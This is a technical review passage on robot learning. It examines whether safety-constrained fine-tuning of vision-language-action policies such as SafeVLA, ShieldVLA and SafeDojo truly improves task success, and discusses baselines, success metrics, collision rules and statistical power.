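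The fetching result is harder to explain, but the two signals differ in accuracy as well as in detail. The yes-or-no signal records actual collisions, while the graded one depends on a model's reading of camera images. In household navigation, the model rated an image from an unsafe episode as riskier than one from a safe episode only 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A low figure is partly expected, because most images from an unsafe episode show nothing dangerous. Still, exact collision records may have been more useful for fetching than finer but noisier scores. In the steering task, replacing the image scores with the simulator's true distance to the obstacle raised success from 32% to 38%, but that gain is about the size of the variation between ShieldVLA's training runs.

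## Extra training, richer scenes and weak baselines

Besides discouraging collisions, constrained fine-tuning gives the robot millions of extra steps of practice with a reward for success, often in new scenes, and its developers spend time adjusting the settings. Any of these additions can raise the success rate. To isolate the effect of the constraint, researchers would have to repeat the same training with the weight on the safety penalty held at zero.

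### How much of the rise comes from practice

Let B be the success rate of the base policy, P the rate after practice on task reward alone, and C the rate after constrained fine-tuning. The total rise splits into two parts:

C − B = (P − B) + (C − P)

P − B is the effect of practice. C − P is the effect of the constraint only if both policies had the same number of training steps, the same scenes and equally careful tuning.

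Zhang and colleagues report all three rates, for SPOC (the base policy), FLaRe (the policy with practice alone) and SafeVLA (the constrained policy). On navigation, the success rate rises by 43.5 percentage points from SPOC to SafeVLA. Practice accounts for 39.2 of those points, and everything that distinguishes SafeVLA from FLaRe accounts for the other 4.3.

| Task | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA | Share of SafeVLA's rise that FLaRe also achieved |
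|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 43.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 90% |
| Pick-up | 86.0% | 91.2% | 92.8% | 76% |
| Fetching | 14.0% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 94% |

About nine tenths of the increase in navigation success therefore did not depend on the constraint. Compared with the base policy alone, constrained training would have appeared to double the success rate.

Practice can also teach skills unrelated to collisions, such as recognizing the target. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of SPOC with a larger visual encoder, trained only by imitation, which succeeded in 38% of navigation episodes. A version that also received the simulator's detections of the target succeeded in 84.9%, close to SafeVLA's rate. Better information about the target more than doubled success, but violations barely changed, from 17.6 to 17.5 per episode. Only about 15% of the second version's episodes failed for any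 reason, including collisions.

### Whether FLaRe had an equal chance

FLaRe trained for at least as many steps as SafeVLA, so longer training can't explain SafeVLA's lead. Hu, Hendrix and colleagues originally trained FLaRe for 20 million steps on navigation and 50 million on each of the other two tasks, which was longer than SafeVLA's training.

It is less clear whether the two policies practiced in the same scenes. Both papers describe the same source, about 150,000 computer-generated houses and more than 800,000 objects to put in them. Zhang and colleagues used these scenes to provoke violations, but they don't state which houses FLaRe trained in. The instructions published with their code direct users to a general collection of houses and mention no separate hazardous set, which suggests that the scenes overlapped heavily. If FLaRe had practiced only in ordinary houses, however, SafeVLA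 would have had more experience with the kind of scene used in the tests.

Uneven tuning could also make the comparison unfair. SafeVLA's published settings largely match those Hu and colleagues chose for FLaRe, including the discount factor, the number of parallel simulations and the cap on each update. These shared settings should favor FLaRe if they favor either policy. But constrained training has more settings to adjust, and Zhang and colleagues tried three cost budgets, three rules for updating the multiplier and several fixed weights.

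Trying several versions and reporting the best one raises the reported score even if no version is better than the others. If three equally good versions have measured success rates that vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of the three will be about 1.7 points above the true rate on average. Zhang and colleagues don't seem to have chosen their update rule this way, because their main results use the standard rule even though the augmented Lagrangian had slightly higher average success.

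FLaRe is also a much stronger baseline than PIRLNav and JSRL, two older fine-tuning methods that Hu and colleagues tested on navigation. Both trained for 60 million steps, three times as many as FLaRe, but succeeded in only 20% and 21% of episodes, compared with 55% for the base policy. A constrained policy with SafeVLA's success rate would have beaten either method by about 65 points, mostly because the baseline's training had failed.

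The other baseline in the SafeVLA study, FLaRe with a penalty for violations, was probably weaker than it had to be. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty at 1 per violation, and success on fetching fell by 15.5 points. Hu and colleagues had earlier taken a FLaRe policy that could already fetch objects and trained it for about six more hours with a penalty of 0.5 per collision. Collisions fell from 10.0 to 3.1 per episode, while success barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.7%.

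That policy may have kept its success because the penalty was smaller, it had learned the task first, or its houses were less hazardous. Whatever the reason, a collision penalty doesn't necessarily make a policy fail at fetching. SafeVLA's 18.7-point lead over the penalized FLaRe on that task is therefore a poor measure of how much an adaptive multiplier helps.

### FLaRe's scores in its original paper

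FLaRe's original scores are another way to check whether it was a weak baseline in the SafeVLA study. The closest tasks in Hu and colleagues' paper have the same 600-step limit and 20 actions, and also take place in houses the robot hasn't seen. The main known difference is that Zhang and colleagues focused on hazards.

| Task | SPOC, FLaRe paper | SPOC, SafeVLA paper | FLaRe, FLaRe paper | FLaRe, SafeVLA paper | SafeVLA |
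|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 55.0% | 43.0% | 85.0% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
| Pick-up | 90.1% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| Fetching | 14.0% | 14.0% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Average | 53.0% | 47.7% | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.0% |

SafeVLA is 1.5 points ahead of FLaRe's original scores on navigation and 1.0 ahead on pick-up, but 3.2 behind on fetching. The averages are nearly equal, so SafeVLA's 3-point lead disappears.

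This comparison could be unfair to SafeVLA, because its navigation tests were probably harder. SPOC scored 12 points lower in them than in the original FLaRe paper, and Poliformer, a policy trained entirely by reinforcement learning, dropped from 85.5% to 80.4%. FLaRe lost only 2.8 points, so the navigation results give no sign that Zhang and colleagues tested a weakened version of FLaRe.

The fetching results are less conclusive. SPOC scored 14.0% in both papers, but FLaRe scored 6.4 points lower in the SafeVLA study than in its own, a drop twice as large as SafeVLA's lead on that task. FLaRe may have had less training in the SafeVLA study, since "at least as many steps" as SafeVLA could mean 25 million, half the original number. The test may also have been harder, even though SPOC's score didn't change. A policy that succeeds only 14% of the time may succeed mainly in the easiest episodes,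 which added hazards might not affect.

### Training in one-room scenes

Varied training scenes affect success much more than the choice between SafeVLA and FLaRe does. When Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA for navigation in one-room scenes, its success rate fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Violations rose from 1.85 to 5.01 per episode, more than twice the limit.

The loss is unsurprising, because a robot that has practiced only in single rooms has had no need to learn how to search one room, find the door and continue in the next. It still did 21.5 points better than the base policy, so about half of SafeVLA's total gain on navigation remained without multi-room practice.

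The richer scenes added 22 points, about five times SafeVLA's lead over FLaRe on navigation. If FLaRe's training scenes were poorer than SafeVLA's by only a fifth of the gap between one-room scenes and full houses, that could explain the entire lead. There is no direct evidence that they were poorer.

Both versions of SafeVLA used the constraint, so the experiment measures the effect of varied scenes, not of the constraint. Training FLaRe in the same one-room scenes would complete the comparison. If FLaRe lost much more than 22 points, the constraint would seem to act like regularization, protecting a policy from the effects of narrow experience. If it lost about the same amount, scene variety and the constraint would affect success independently.

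### Higher success with nothing to avoid

A safety method can raise success even in scenes without obstacles. *VLA-Stem* tested the AEGIS filter and also introduced a small network that sits between a VLA and the robot arm. The VLA, π0.5, stays frozen and proposes a short path for the gripper. The small network takes in this path, the arm's position and the locations of any obstacles, and outputs the motion that the arm carries out.

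The network learns by reinforcement learning from a reward with three parts:

r = w_task r_task + w_coll r_coll + w_guide r_guide

The term r_task rewards completing the task, with a one-time bonus for grasping the object. The collision term r_coll is −1 when the robot collides or breaks a spatial limit, and 0 otherwise. The guidance term r_guide is based on exp(−kd), where d is the gripper's distance from the path that the VLA proposed and k sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. This term still allows the network to slow down or wait. The weights w change during training.

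Training began with 38.0 million simulated steps without obstacles, followed by 23.7 million with fixed obstacles and 20.6 million with moving ones, or about 82 million in total. *VLA-Stem* then compared the frozen VLA with and without the trained network in obstacle-free scenes, using 3,200 episodes per setting:

| Task without obstacles | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with the added network |
|---|---|---|
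| Picking up a cube | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Stacking cubes | 74.5% | 75.2% |
| Stowing household objects | 61.4% | 70.6% |

With no obstacle to avoid, success on stowing rose by 9.2 points, three times SafeVLA's average lead over FLaRe. This is most likely because the added network practiced with rewards for millions of steps, whereas the VLA had learned each task by imitating 100 demonstrations. *VLA-Stem* doesn't specify whether the network in the obstacle-free tests had completed all three stages, so the gain may reflect only the first 38 million steps.

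The network also learned from a teacher, a second policy that received extra information during training, such as the position of the target object. Without the teacher, success on obstacle-free stowing was 29.0%, compared with 61.4% for the VLA alone. Success was also low, at 28.9%, when training compared the network's actions with the VLA's at every step instead of measuring the distance to the path. Training choices unrelated to safety changed success by more than 40 points.

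These experiments show that a robot with a new safety method can complete more tasks for reasons other than avoiding obstacles. They don't rule out some benefit from the collision term, because *VLA-Stem* includes no version with that term's weight set to zero.

Studies of reinforcement learning without any safety cost report even larger gains. In *π_RL* (2025), the VLA π0.5 first learned from a small set of demonstrations, then practiced with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Its success on LIBERO's long tasks rose from 43.9% to 94.0%, but it had unusually large room to improve because it had learned from so few demonstrations. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that a different training method raised π0's success on a cube-transfer task from about 40% to over 65%.

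Gains from practice can also carry over to real robots. Hu and colleagues tested SPOC and FLaRe in a real apartment, where the robot had to find six kinds of object from three starting points each. SPOC succeeded in 9 of 18 attempts, while FLaRe, which had practiced in simulation for task reward alone, succeeded in 17.

Practice can change success by 10 to 50 points, so a modest difference in its amount or quality could produce a 3-point lead. A claim that the constraint raised success therefore needs a baseline with closely matched practice.

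### Controls that would separate the causes

A zero-weight run would repeat SafeVLA's constrained fine-tuning without letting the safety cost influence the policy. Setting the Lagrange multiplier λ's initial value and step size to zero would make training score each action only by its effect on the task. The base policy, scenes, number of steps and all other settings would stay the same. Repeating the run in one-room scenes would also provide the missing comparison for scene variety.

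FLaRe approximates a run with zero weight on safety, apart from the doubts about scenes and tuning. Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated walkers, as did Tayal and Nambi with a TurtleBot. But the rule for the walkers was already standard practice, and the TurtleBot results are safe success rates rather than overall task success rates.

A zero-weight run measures the total effect of adding the cost, but it can't show whether the cost works by preventing collisions. A sham cost would help answer that by penalizing something harmless, such as driving over a rug, about as often as the real cost penalizes collisions. The robot would still have to obey a rule and take detours, and the weight on its task would fall in the same way, but the rule would have nothing to do with danger.

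If the sham cost raised success as much as the collision cost, fewer collisions would probably not explain the gain. The lower weight on the task might instead have made training more stable, which is conceivable because FLaRe's training works only with a small learning rate. If only the collision cost raised success, fewer collisions would be a much more convincing explanation.

The robot must be able to avoid the sham cost. If the cost instead occurred at random, 11.60 times per episode with a budget of 2.32, no policy could reduce it, and λ would grow by 0.325 with every update. After 100 updates, λ would be about 32.5 and the task would have only 3% of the total weight. Success would probably collapse, but only because the control was badly designed.

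The two penalties that Hu and colleagues added to FLaRe on fetching come close to a sham-cost comparison. One copy of the policy received a penalty for every step and another a penalty for every collision:

| Added penalty | Success | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 10.0 |
| 0.01 per step | 65.7% | 10.0 |
| 0.5 per collision | 66.7% | 3.1 |

The collision penalty prevented about 70% of the collisions, but the robot succeeded only 1 point more often than with the step penalty, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If most of those collisions had been ruining the task, the difference should have been larger. The step penalty is an imperfect sham control because it encourages the robot to hurry. Hu and colleagues don't mention giving the no-penalty policy the same extra training.

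To tune every method equally, researchers would have to give each one the same number of trial settings and training runs, and choose among them using houses kept out of the final test. *VLA-Stem* did part of this for its baselines. It tuned AEGIS on separate validation episodes and trained another baseline, a VLA that imitates planned paths around obstacles, with several different numbers of demonstrations.

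The retrained VLA performed best with 1,500 demonstrations and worse with 2,000, so testing only one number chosen in advance could have understated its ability. Even the best version was a weak baseline on some tasks. Its safe success rate at stacking cubes among fixed obstacles was 0.6%, compared with 17.3% for the original π0.5. According to *VLA-Stem*, the retrained VLA often failed at precise movements that the original could perform. A safety method may outperform such a baseline only because it avoids the damage done by retraining.

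## Success measures that count collisions as failures

A robot's reported success rate can also rise because of how researchers define success. If an episode counts as a success only when it contains no safety violation, preventing violations raises the score even if the robot completes no more tasks.

The safe success rate is the product of two quantities:

safe success rate = success rate × share of successes without a violation

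Suppose the mug-fetching robot delivers the mug in 80 of 100 episodes, 30 of them without a violation. After safety training it delivers the mug in only 70 episodes, but 60 of them are free of violations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 70% |
| Share of successes without a violation | 37.5% | 85.7% |
| Safe success rate | 30% | 60% |

The safe success rate doubles, although the robot fails 10 more times. Losing 10 deliveries would by itself have lowered safe success by 3.75 percentage points, but a larger share of the remaining 70 were clean, which raised it by 33.75 points. Safe success rises whenever the share of successes that are clean grows by a larger factor than the success rate shrinks. Real robots showed the same pattern in trials by Huang and colleagues, where the filter raised safe successes from 0 to 18 of 80 while total successes fell from 36 to 18.

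Pham and colleagues found that different parts of a single filter can drive the two measures. They tested ETP-R1, one of their six navigation policies, under the blocking rule:

| Filter | Success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% |
| Turns away from spots where the robot was already blocked | 57.6% | 29.1% |
| Stops the robot when depth images show an obstacle ahead | 52.9% | 39.2% |
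| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% |

Turning away after a collision accounted for the whole gain in success but did not raise safe success, because an episode with a collision already contains a violation. Stopping before contact mostly affected safe success. In this case, the robot completed more tasks mainly because it stopped pushing against obstacles it had already hit.

### Three ways to score a collision

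Many benchmarks ignore collisions when they score success. The standard checks in LIBERO and in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, test only whether the robot reached the goal before time ran out. Fan and colleagues left these checks unchanged and measured safety separately.

Other benchmarks end the episode when collisions exceed a limit. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), a robot navigating to a given point fails once it exceeds 40 collisions. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), which compared simulated and real navigation, introduced this limit to protect the robot. It observed that a robot with more than 40 collisions is usually stuck and likely to fail anyway, so the limit probably changes few outcomes. Tayal and Nambi's robot-arm task is much stricter. Touching the obstacle ends the episode, so no successful episode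 includes contact with it.

A benchmark can also let an episode continue after a violation but count it as a failure. LIBERO-Safety, by Cui and colleagues, does this. Fan and colleagues point out that its success rates therefore differ from those of ordinary LIBERO.

Even when the score ignores collisions, the simulator has to determine what happens after one. The results of Pham and colleagues show how much this matters for navigation:

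| Policy | Success, sliding | Safe success, sliding | Success, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 29% | 31.4% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 38% | 50.5% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 34% | 41.5% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 34% | 27.7% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 18% | 12.1% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 13% | 10.4% |

OmniNav has the highest success rate when robots can slide along walls, but ranks third when walls block them and fourth when only collision-free successes count. When walls block robots, the success rate still counts every robot that arrives, whereas the collision-free measure counts a robot that arrives after a collision as a failure.

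According to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), policies trained with sliding learn to exploit it by taking routes that appear to pass through walls. These policies fail badly on a real robot because its bump sensors force it to stop on contact. The paper's benchmark therefore disables sliding.

Papers still treat sliding inconsistently. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examined the code of several navigation methods and found that all but one disabled sliding. The exception, FGPrompt, allowed it in both training and testing, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. Of the papers on following written directions that Pham and colleagues surveyed, only three stated whether they allowed sliding.

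The result also depends on how collisions are detected. Some programs infer a collision when the robot fails to move, which misses most collisions if the robot can slide. When sliding was allowed, this method found collisions in only 6.4% of ETP-R1's successes, while the simulator's own record showed them in 41.7%.

### ShieldVLA's lead of 0.13

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA, which trains for reward only where it estimates the robot to be safe, improves "task success rate by +0.13" over SafeVLA. Because they count only violation-free episodes as successes, the headline is a gain in safe success:

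| Task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around circles | 22% | 32% | 10 |
| TurtleBot navigation | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Household navigation | 59% | 68% | 9 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 15 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 34% | 45% | 11 |
| Average | 36.6% | 49.6% | 13 |

The two household tasks come from the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues created for SafeVLA, which makes it possible to compare SafeVLA's scores under the two definitions:

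| Task | Success, Zhang and colleagues | Success, Tayal and Nambi | Violations, Zhang and colleagues | Violations, Tayal and Nambi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 86.5% | 59% | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| Fetching | 63.7% | 34% | 8.08 | 8.98 |

SafeVLA's violations are similar in both papers, but its success rate is 27.5 points lower on navigation and 29.7 points lower on fetching in the paper with the stricter definition of success. That definition probably explains most of the gap. If the policies were equally capable in both papers, about 68% of SafeVLA's successful navigation episodes and 53% of its successful fetching episodes were free of violations.

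ShieldVLA's 68% on navigation therefore doesn't show that it reached more goals than SafeVLA. SafeVLA reached the goal in 86.5% of episodes, and a policy with that rate would score 68% if 79% of its successes were collision-free. ShieldVLA could also have reached fewer goals than SafeVLA, since the published figures show only that its ordinary success rate was at least 68%.

The TurtleBot task shows how far the two measures can diverge. The obstacle stands on the line between the robot and its goal, and the cost is the number of steps the robot spends inside the obstacle's radius. Tayal and Nambi specify that there is no physical collision, so a robot could drive straight through the obstacle, reach the ball and receive a failing score. Avoiding the obstacle therefore can't help the robot by keeping it from getting stuck, yet ShieldVLA gained most on this task.

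The robot-arm task differs because contact ends the episode. ShieldVLA's 11-point lead there means the arm reached the target more often under that rule. Without the cutoff, an arm that brushed the obstacle might still have reached the target. For the steering task, an appendix describes success simply as the share of episodes that reach the goal, which conflicts with the definition in the main text.

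Tayal and Nambi describe the unconstrained policy as fine-tuned without a safety mechanism and state that all methods had the same amount of training, but its scores are close to those of imitation policies. In navigation, it had 45% success and a cost of 13.2, while the imitation-only SPOC in the SafeVLA paper had 43% success and a cost of 13.5. In fetching, it scored 15% and SPOC 14%, while FLaRe, which was trained for task reward, reached 60.5%. For the TurtleBot, another table lists an imitation policy at about 30%, the same as the unconstrained policy.

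These similarities don't prove that the unconstrained policy had learned only by imitation. If it had, SafeVLA's and ShieldVLA's leads over it would include the benefit of millions of steps of practice. It would also be unclear whether success was measured under the strict definition. Safe success can't exceed ordinary success, so SPOC could score about 45% under that definition only if almost all its successes were free of violations, which is unlikely for a policy with 13 violations per episode.

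### SafeDojo's gain of 8.25 points

Unlike Tayal and Nambi, *SafeDojo* reports both measures. Its policy practices inside a video model, which predicts what the camera would show after each action, and separate networks estimate task progress and the risk of contact. In SafeLIBERO scenes with an obstacle near the target, SafeDojo's safe success was 8.25 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's. Ordinary success rose by even more, 10.25 points:

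| Method | Success | Safe success | Share of successes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with the AEGIS filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 88% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 74% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 83% |
| WMPO, practice in a video model without a constraint | 60.6% | 44.9% | 74% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 83% |

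Almost the same share of SafeDojo's and SafeVLA's successes were free of collisions, so SafeDojo's entire lead in safe success came from completing more tasks. The safety constraint can't explain this gain in task ability, because both methods have one. The more likely cause is how they practice. SafeDojo led WMPO, which also practices in a video model, by 3.9 points in ordinary success.

The comparison between SafeVLA and PPO is more informative about the constraint, because PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, was trained from the same starting policy on task reward alone. On average, SafeVLA's safe success was 5.1 points higher than PPO's, but its ordinary success was only 0.1 points higher. The difference in ordinary success varied by task, with SafeVLA leading by 6 points on both the Spatial and Object tasks but trailing by 11 on the long ones.

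One test placed obstacles in the arm's path, a setting none of the methods had trained on. There the constrained policy, SafeVLA, did complete more tasks than PPO, succeeding in 56.5% of episodes compared with 52.1%. SafeDojo's results were almost the same as SafeVLA's, with 57.0% success compared with 56.5%, and 49.6% safe success compared with 49.5%.

The table also shows why neither factor of safe success is enough on its own. The AEGIS filter produced the highest share of clean successes but the lowest safe success, because it lowered ordinary success by 20 points. On the Goal tasks, WMPO had higher ordinary success than SafeDojo (85.5% versus 80.0%) but lower safe success (71.5% versus 78.5%).

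*SafeDojo* also tests more directly whether safety improves completion. On one task, replacing constrained training with unconstrained training lowered success from 60% to 40% and safe success from 48% to 34%. The paper's explanation is that shortcuts through obstacles block the arm, loosen its grip and push the target away. The large drop supports the idea that preventing collisions helps.

However, success on the same task depended heavily on the initial weight on safety. It was 46% with a weight of 0.1, 74% with 0.2 and 36% with 0.6. Keeping the weight fixed instead of letting it adapt raised success from 60% to 68% but lowered safe success from 48% to 46%. A result from one task at one setting is therefore weak evidence for a general benefit.

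### How often robots succeed unsafely

Current policies often complete tasks with violations, so a stricter definition can lower their scores considerably:

| Study | Policies and tasks | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 18 policies, tabletop tasks | 16–25% |
| Fan and colleagues | 9 policies, kitchen tasks | 38–56% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 4 policies, tasks with built-in hazards | 12.5–37.5% |
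| Pham and colleagues | 6 policies, navigation with sliding | 38.5–56.8% |
| *SafeStage* | 4 policies, tasks with an unsafe shortcut | 71% overall |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. *SafeStage* includes only tasks that a robot can complete either directly but unsafely, or safely with more care. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on top of the can, and the bottle falls if the robot moves the can straight away. The benchmark's 71% is therefore an estimate for situations designed to make violations likely, not for ordinary housework.

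The rules can also make a task impossible to complete safely. Fan and colleagues found one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, in which every success included a violation, so all nine policies would score zero under a strict measure. The task may require contact that the rules forbid, or the policies may all make the same avoidable error.

The most successful policies are also the safest on some benchmarks but not on others. Lyu and colleagues tested four policies and found the same ranking on every measure. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded most often and had the smallest share of unsafe successes, while ACT came last on both. The researchers conclude that safe behavior depends on the same perception and control skills as task completion.

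The agreement was much weaker among the 27 combinations of policy and benchmark that Fan and colleagues studied. They measured it with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Within a group of tasks, the tau between success and the share of violation-free episodes averaged 0.34, so the two rankings put about two thirds of the policy pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of five task groups.

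A ranking by safe success can hide disagreement between rankings by success and by safety. In the kitchen tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first by success but sixth of nine by its share of violation-free episodes. It ranked first by safe success, at 44.2%, because it completed so many more tasks than the others. When policies differ greatly in ability, safe success may mostly reflect ability.

In *SafeStage*, Cosmos3 had both the highest success and the highest safe success, but GR00T ended its episodes with the fewest unsafe situations. GR00T completed only about 11% of its tasks, so it rarely got far enough to leave an object in an unstable position.

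### What the stricter measure is good for

The argument for counting violations as failures is that people don't want a robot to complete a task by breaking things. Someone who asks a robot to put the coffee can on a plate would not be satisfied if it smashed the bottle on the way. That episode still counts as a full success under the ordinary success rate, so a developer who optimizes for that rate has no reason to prefer a robot that avoids the bottle. Safe success is the better measure for deciding whether a robot is fit for a home.

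A success measure that counts collisions as failures can also guide training. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successful runs by π0.5 that started from the same position, then trained the policy to prefer the safe ones. On a set of tabletop tasks, average safe success rose from 85.0% to 90.5%, while ordinary success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. Most users would welcome that change, but it doesn't mean the robot completed more tasks.

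The safe success rate can't show whether safety helps robots complete tasks. Because it counts any run with a collision as a failure, fewer collisions will tend to raise it even when collisions have no effect on the task. To test whether collisions ruin tasks, researchers need a measure that doesn't already count them as failures. The ordinary success rate works if the simulator gives collisions realistic consequences. If a simulated robot can slide along every wall, the ordinary rate will understate how much avoiding walls would help a real robot.

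### Reporting all four outcomes

Studies of safety methods should report all four combinations of success and violation, as Lyu and colleagues do. In the mug-fetching example, the full results might be:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no violation | 30 | 60 |
| Completed, at least one violation | 50 | 10 |
| Not completed, no violation | 5 | 25 |
| Not completed, at least one violation | 15 | 5 |

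The robot now commits far fewer violations, but it also has 20 more failures that involve no violation, which suggests that it has become too cautious or can't find its way around obstacles. Neither the success rate nor the safe success rate would show this.

The extra reporting costs almost nothing. If S is the success rate, Q the safe success rate and V the share of episodes with a violation, the four outcomes are:

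- completed without a violation: Q
- completed with a violation: S − Q
- not completed, without a violation: 1 − V − Q
- not completed, with a violation: V − (S − Q)

An average number of violations per episode can't replace V, because a few very bad episodes can dominate it.

Reporting only one of the four outcomes can make a harmful change look useful. When *SafeStage* added a description of the specific hazard to the robots' instructions, unsafe successes fell from 23.9% to 16.1% of episodes because the robots succeeded less often overall. Safe successes also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%, and the share of episodes with a violation rose slightly.

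If both policies start from the same positions, researchers can also count the episodes whose outcomes changed. With the full filter of Pham and colleagues, ETP-R1 succeeded in 173 episodes that it had previously failed and failed in 46 that it had previously completed. Breaking these changes down by violation would show how many unsafe successes became safe and how many became failures. Researchers should also report the thresholds for a violation and the rule for what happens after a collision, since changing either can alter the counts even if the robot stays the same.

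## Sampling error and variation between training runs

SafeVLA completed 81.0% of its test episodes and FLaRe completed 78.0%. Testing the same policies in new houses would change both figures somewhat, and so would retraining the policies from the same starting point. SafeVLA's lead of 3 percentage points is convincing only if it is large compared with these random changes.

### The error in SafeVLA's gain

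Suppose one policy succeeds in a share p₁ of n episodes and another in a share p₂ of n episodes. If all the episodes are independent, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one, is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For navigation, the standard error of the difference is √(0.865 × 0.135/200 + 0.822 × 0.178/200) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, so SafeVLA's gain of 4.3 points is 1.2 standard errors from zero. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in 5% of tests when there is no true difference. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured value.

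| Task | Episodes per policy | Gain (points) | Standard error | Gain / standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 200 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.2 | −2.8 to 11.4 |
| Pick-up | 171 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 0.5 | −4.1 to 7.3 |
| Fetching | 172 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 | −7.0 to 13.4 |
| Average | 543 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | −1.5 to 7.6 |

If the two policies were equally good, an average gap of 3 points or more in either direction would still appear in about 19% of such tests.

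This doesn't mean that the gain is zero. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) expresses this kind of uncertainty as the probability that the policy with the lower observed success rate is actually better. In its example, one policy makes a pancake in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, which leaves an 11% probability that the second is better. A similar calculation comparing SafeVLA with FLaRe, starting with no preference for either policy, gives about a 10% probability that FLaRe has the higher true success rate.

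It is reasonable to treat the episodes as independent here, because Zhang and colleagues used 200 houses for 200 navigation tasks and a similar setup for the other two task types. *Physical AI* points out that attempts on real robots can resemble each other when they share a setup or operator, and the formula then understates the error. The exact number of episodes is slightly uncertain, because FLaRe's 82.2% on navigation would be 164.4 successes out of 200. Zhang and colleagues may have repeated or left out some episodes.

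### Testing both policies in the same houses

A paired test compares the two policies house by house, so that differences in difficulty between houses partly cancel. Let b be the number of episodes that only SafeVLA completed and c the number that only FLaRe completed. Episodes with the same outcome for both policies don't affect the difference, and the distance from zero in standard errors is roughly

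(b − c) / √(b + c)

On navigation, SafeVLA completed about 9 more episodes than FLaRe. If the two policies' successes in a given house were unrelated, SafeVLA would complete about 31 episodes that FLaRe failed, and FLaRe would complete about 22 that SafeVLA failed. The gain would then be 1.2 standard errors from zero, as before. If both policies mostly failed in the same difficult houses, those counts might be 12 and 3, and the same gain would be 2.3 standard errors from zero. An exact version of the test would reach significance only if FLaRe completed 4 or fewer episodes that SafeVLA failed.

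Over all three tasks, SafeVLA's lead of about 17 episodes would be statistically significant if the two policies had different outcomes in no more than about 75 of the 543 episodes. If their outcomes were unrelated, they would differ in about 159 episodes. The gain could be significant, but checking would require both policies' results for each episode, which Zhang and colleagues don't publish.

Comparing two policies episode by episode helps most when they are nearly identical. The full filter that Pham and colleagues added to ETP-R1 changed the outcome of only 219 of 1,839 episodes, improving 173 and worsening 46. The gain is 4.2 standard errors from zero if the two runs are treated as separate samples, and 8.6 in a paired test. SafeVLA and FLaRe probably have the same outcome less often, because each trained separately for millions of steps.

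Success rates can vary between tests even when the scenes are identical. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated tests of a VLA that generates its actions partly at random, and found that this randomness alone shifted average success by 2–3%.

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, used paired tests to check claims of record performance. They found every combination of outcomes that could have produced each pair of published averages, and counted a gain as provably significant only if all of them passed the test. On LIBERO, 19.8% of the claims met this standard. Many of the others could be significant or not, depending on the unpublished outcomes. SafeVLA's navigation gain could also be significant or not, because it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0 standard errors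 from zero, depending on b and c.

### How many episodes a 3-point gain needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

unpaired episodes. Detecting a rise from 78% to 81% takes 7.84 × (0.172 + 0.154) / 0.0009, or about 2,800 episodes per policy. SafeVLA's tests had 543. With that many, a true gain of 3 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time.

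A small test also exaggerates the gains it detects. With SafeVLA's standard error, a measured gain must be at least 4.6 points to be statistically significant. If the true gain were 3 points, every significant measured gain would overstate it by at least half.

The number of attempts needed to detect a difference between two policies falls quickly as the difference grows. According to *Physical AI*, telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 attempts per policy. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) estimates that detecting a 5-point difference with a paired test takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of attempts for each kind of object. Most robot studies are far smaller. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 VLA papers and found that they typically reported 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. SafeVLA's tests were large by comparison.

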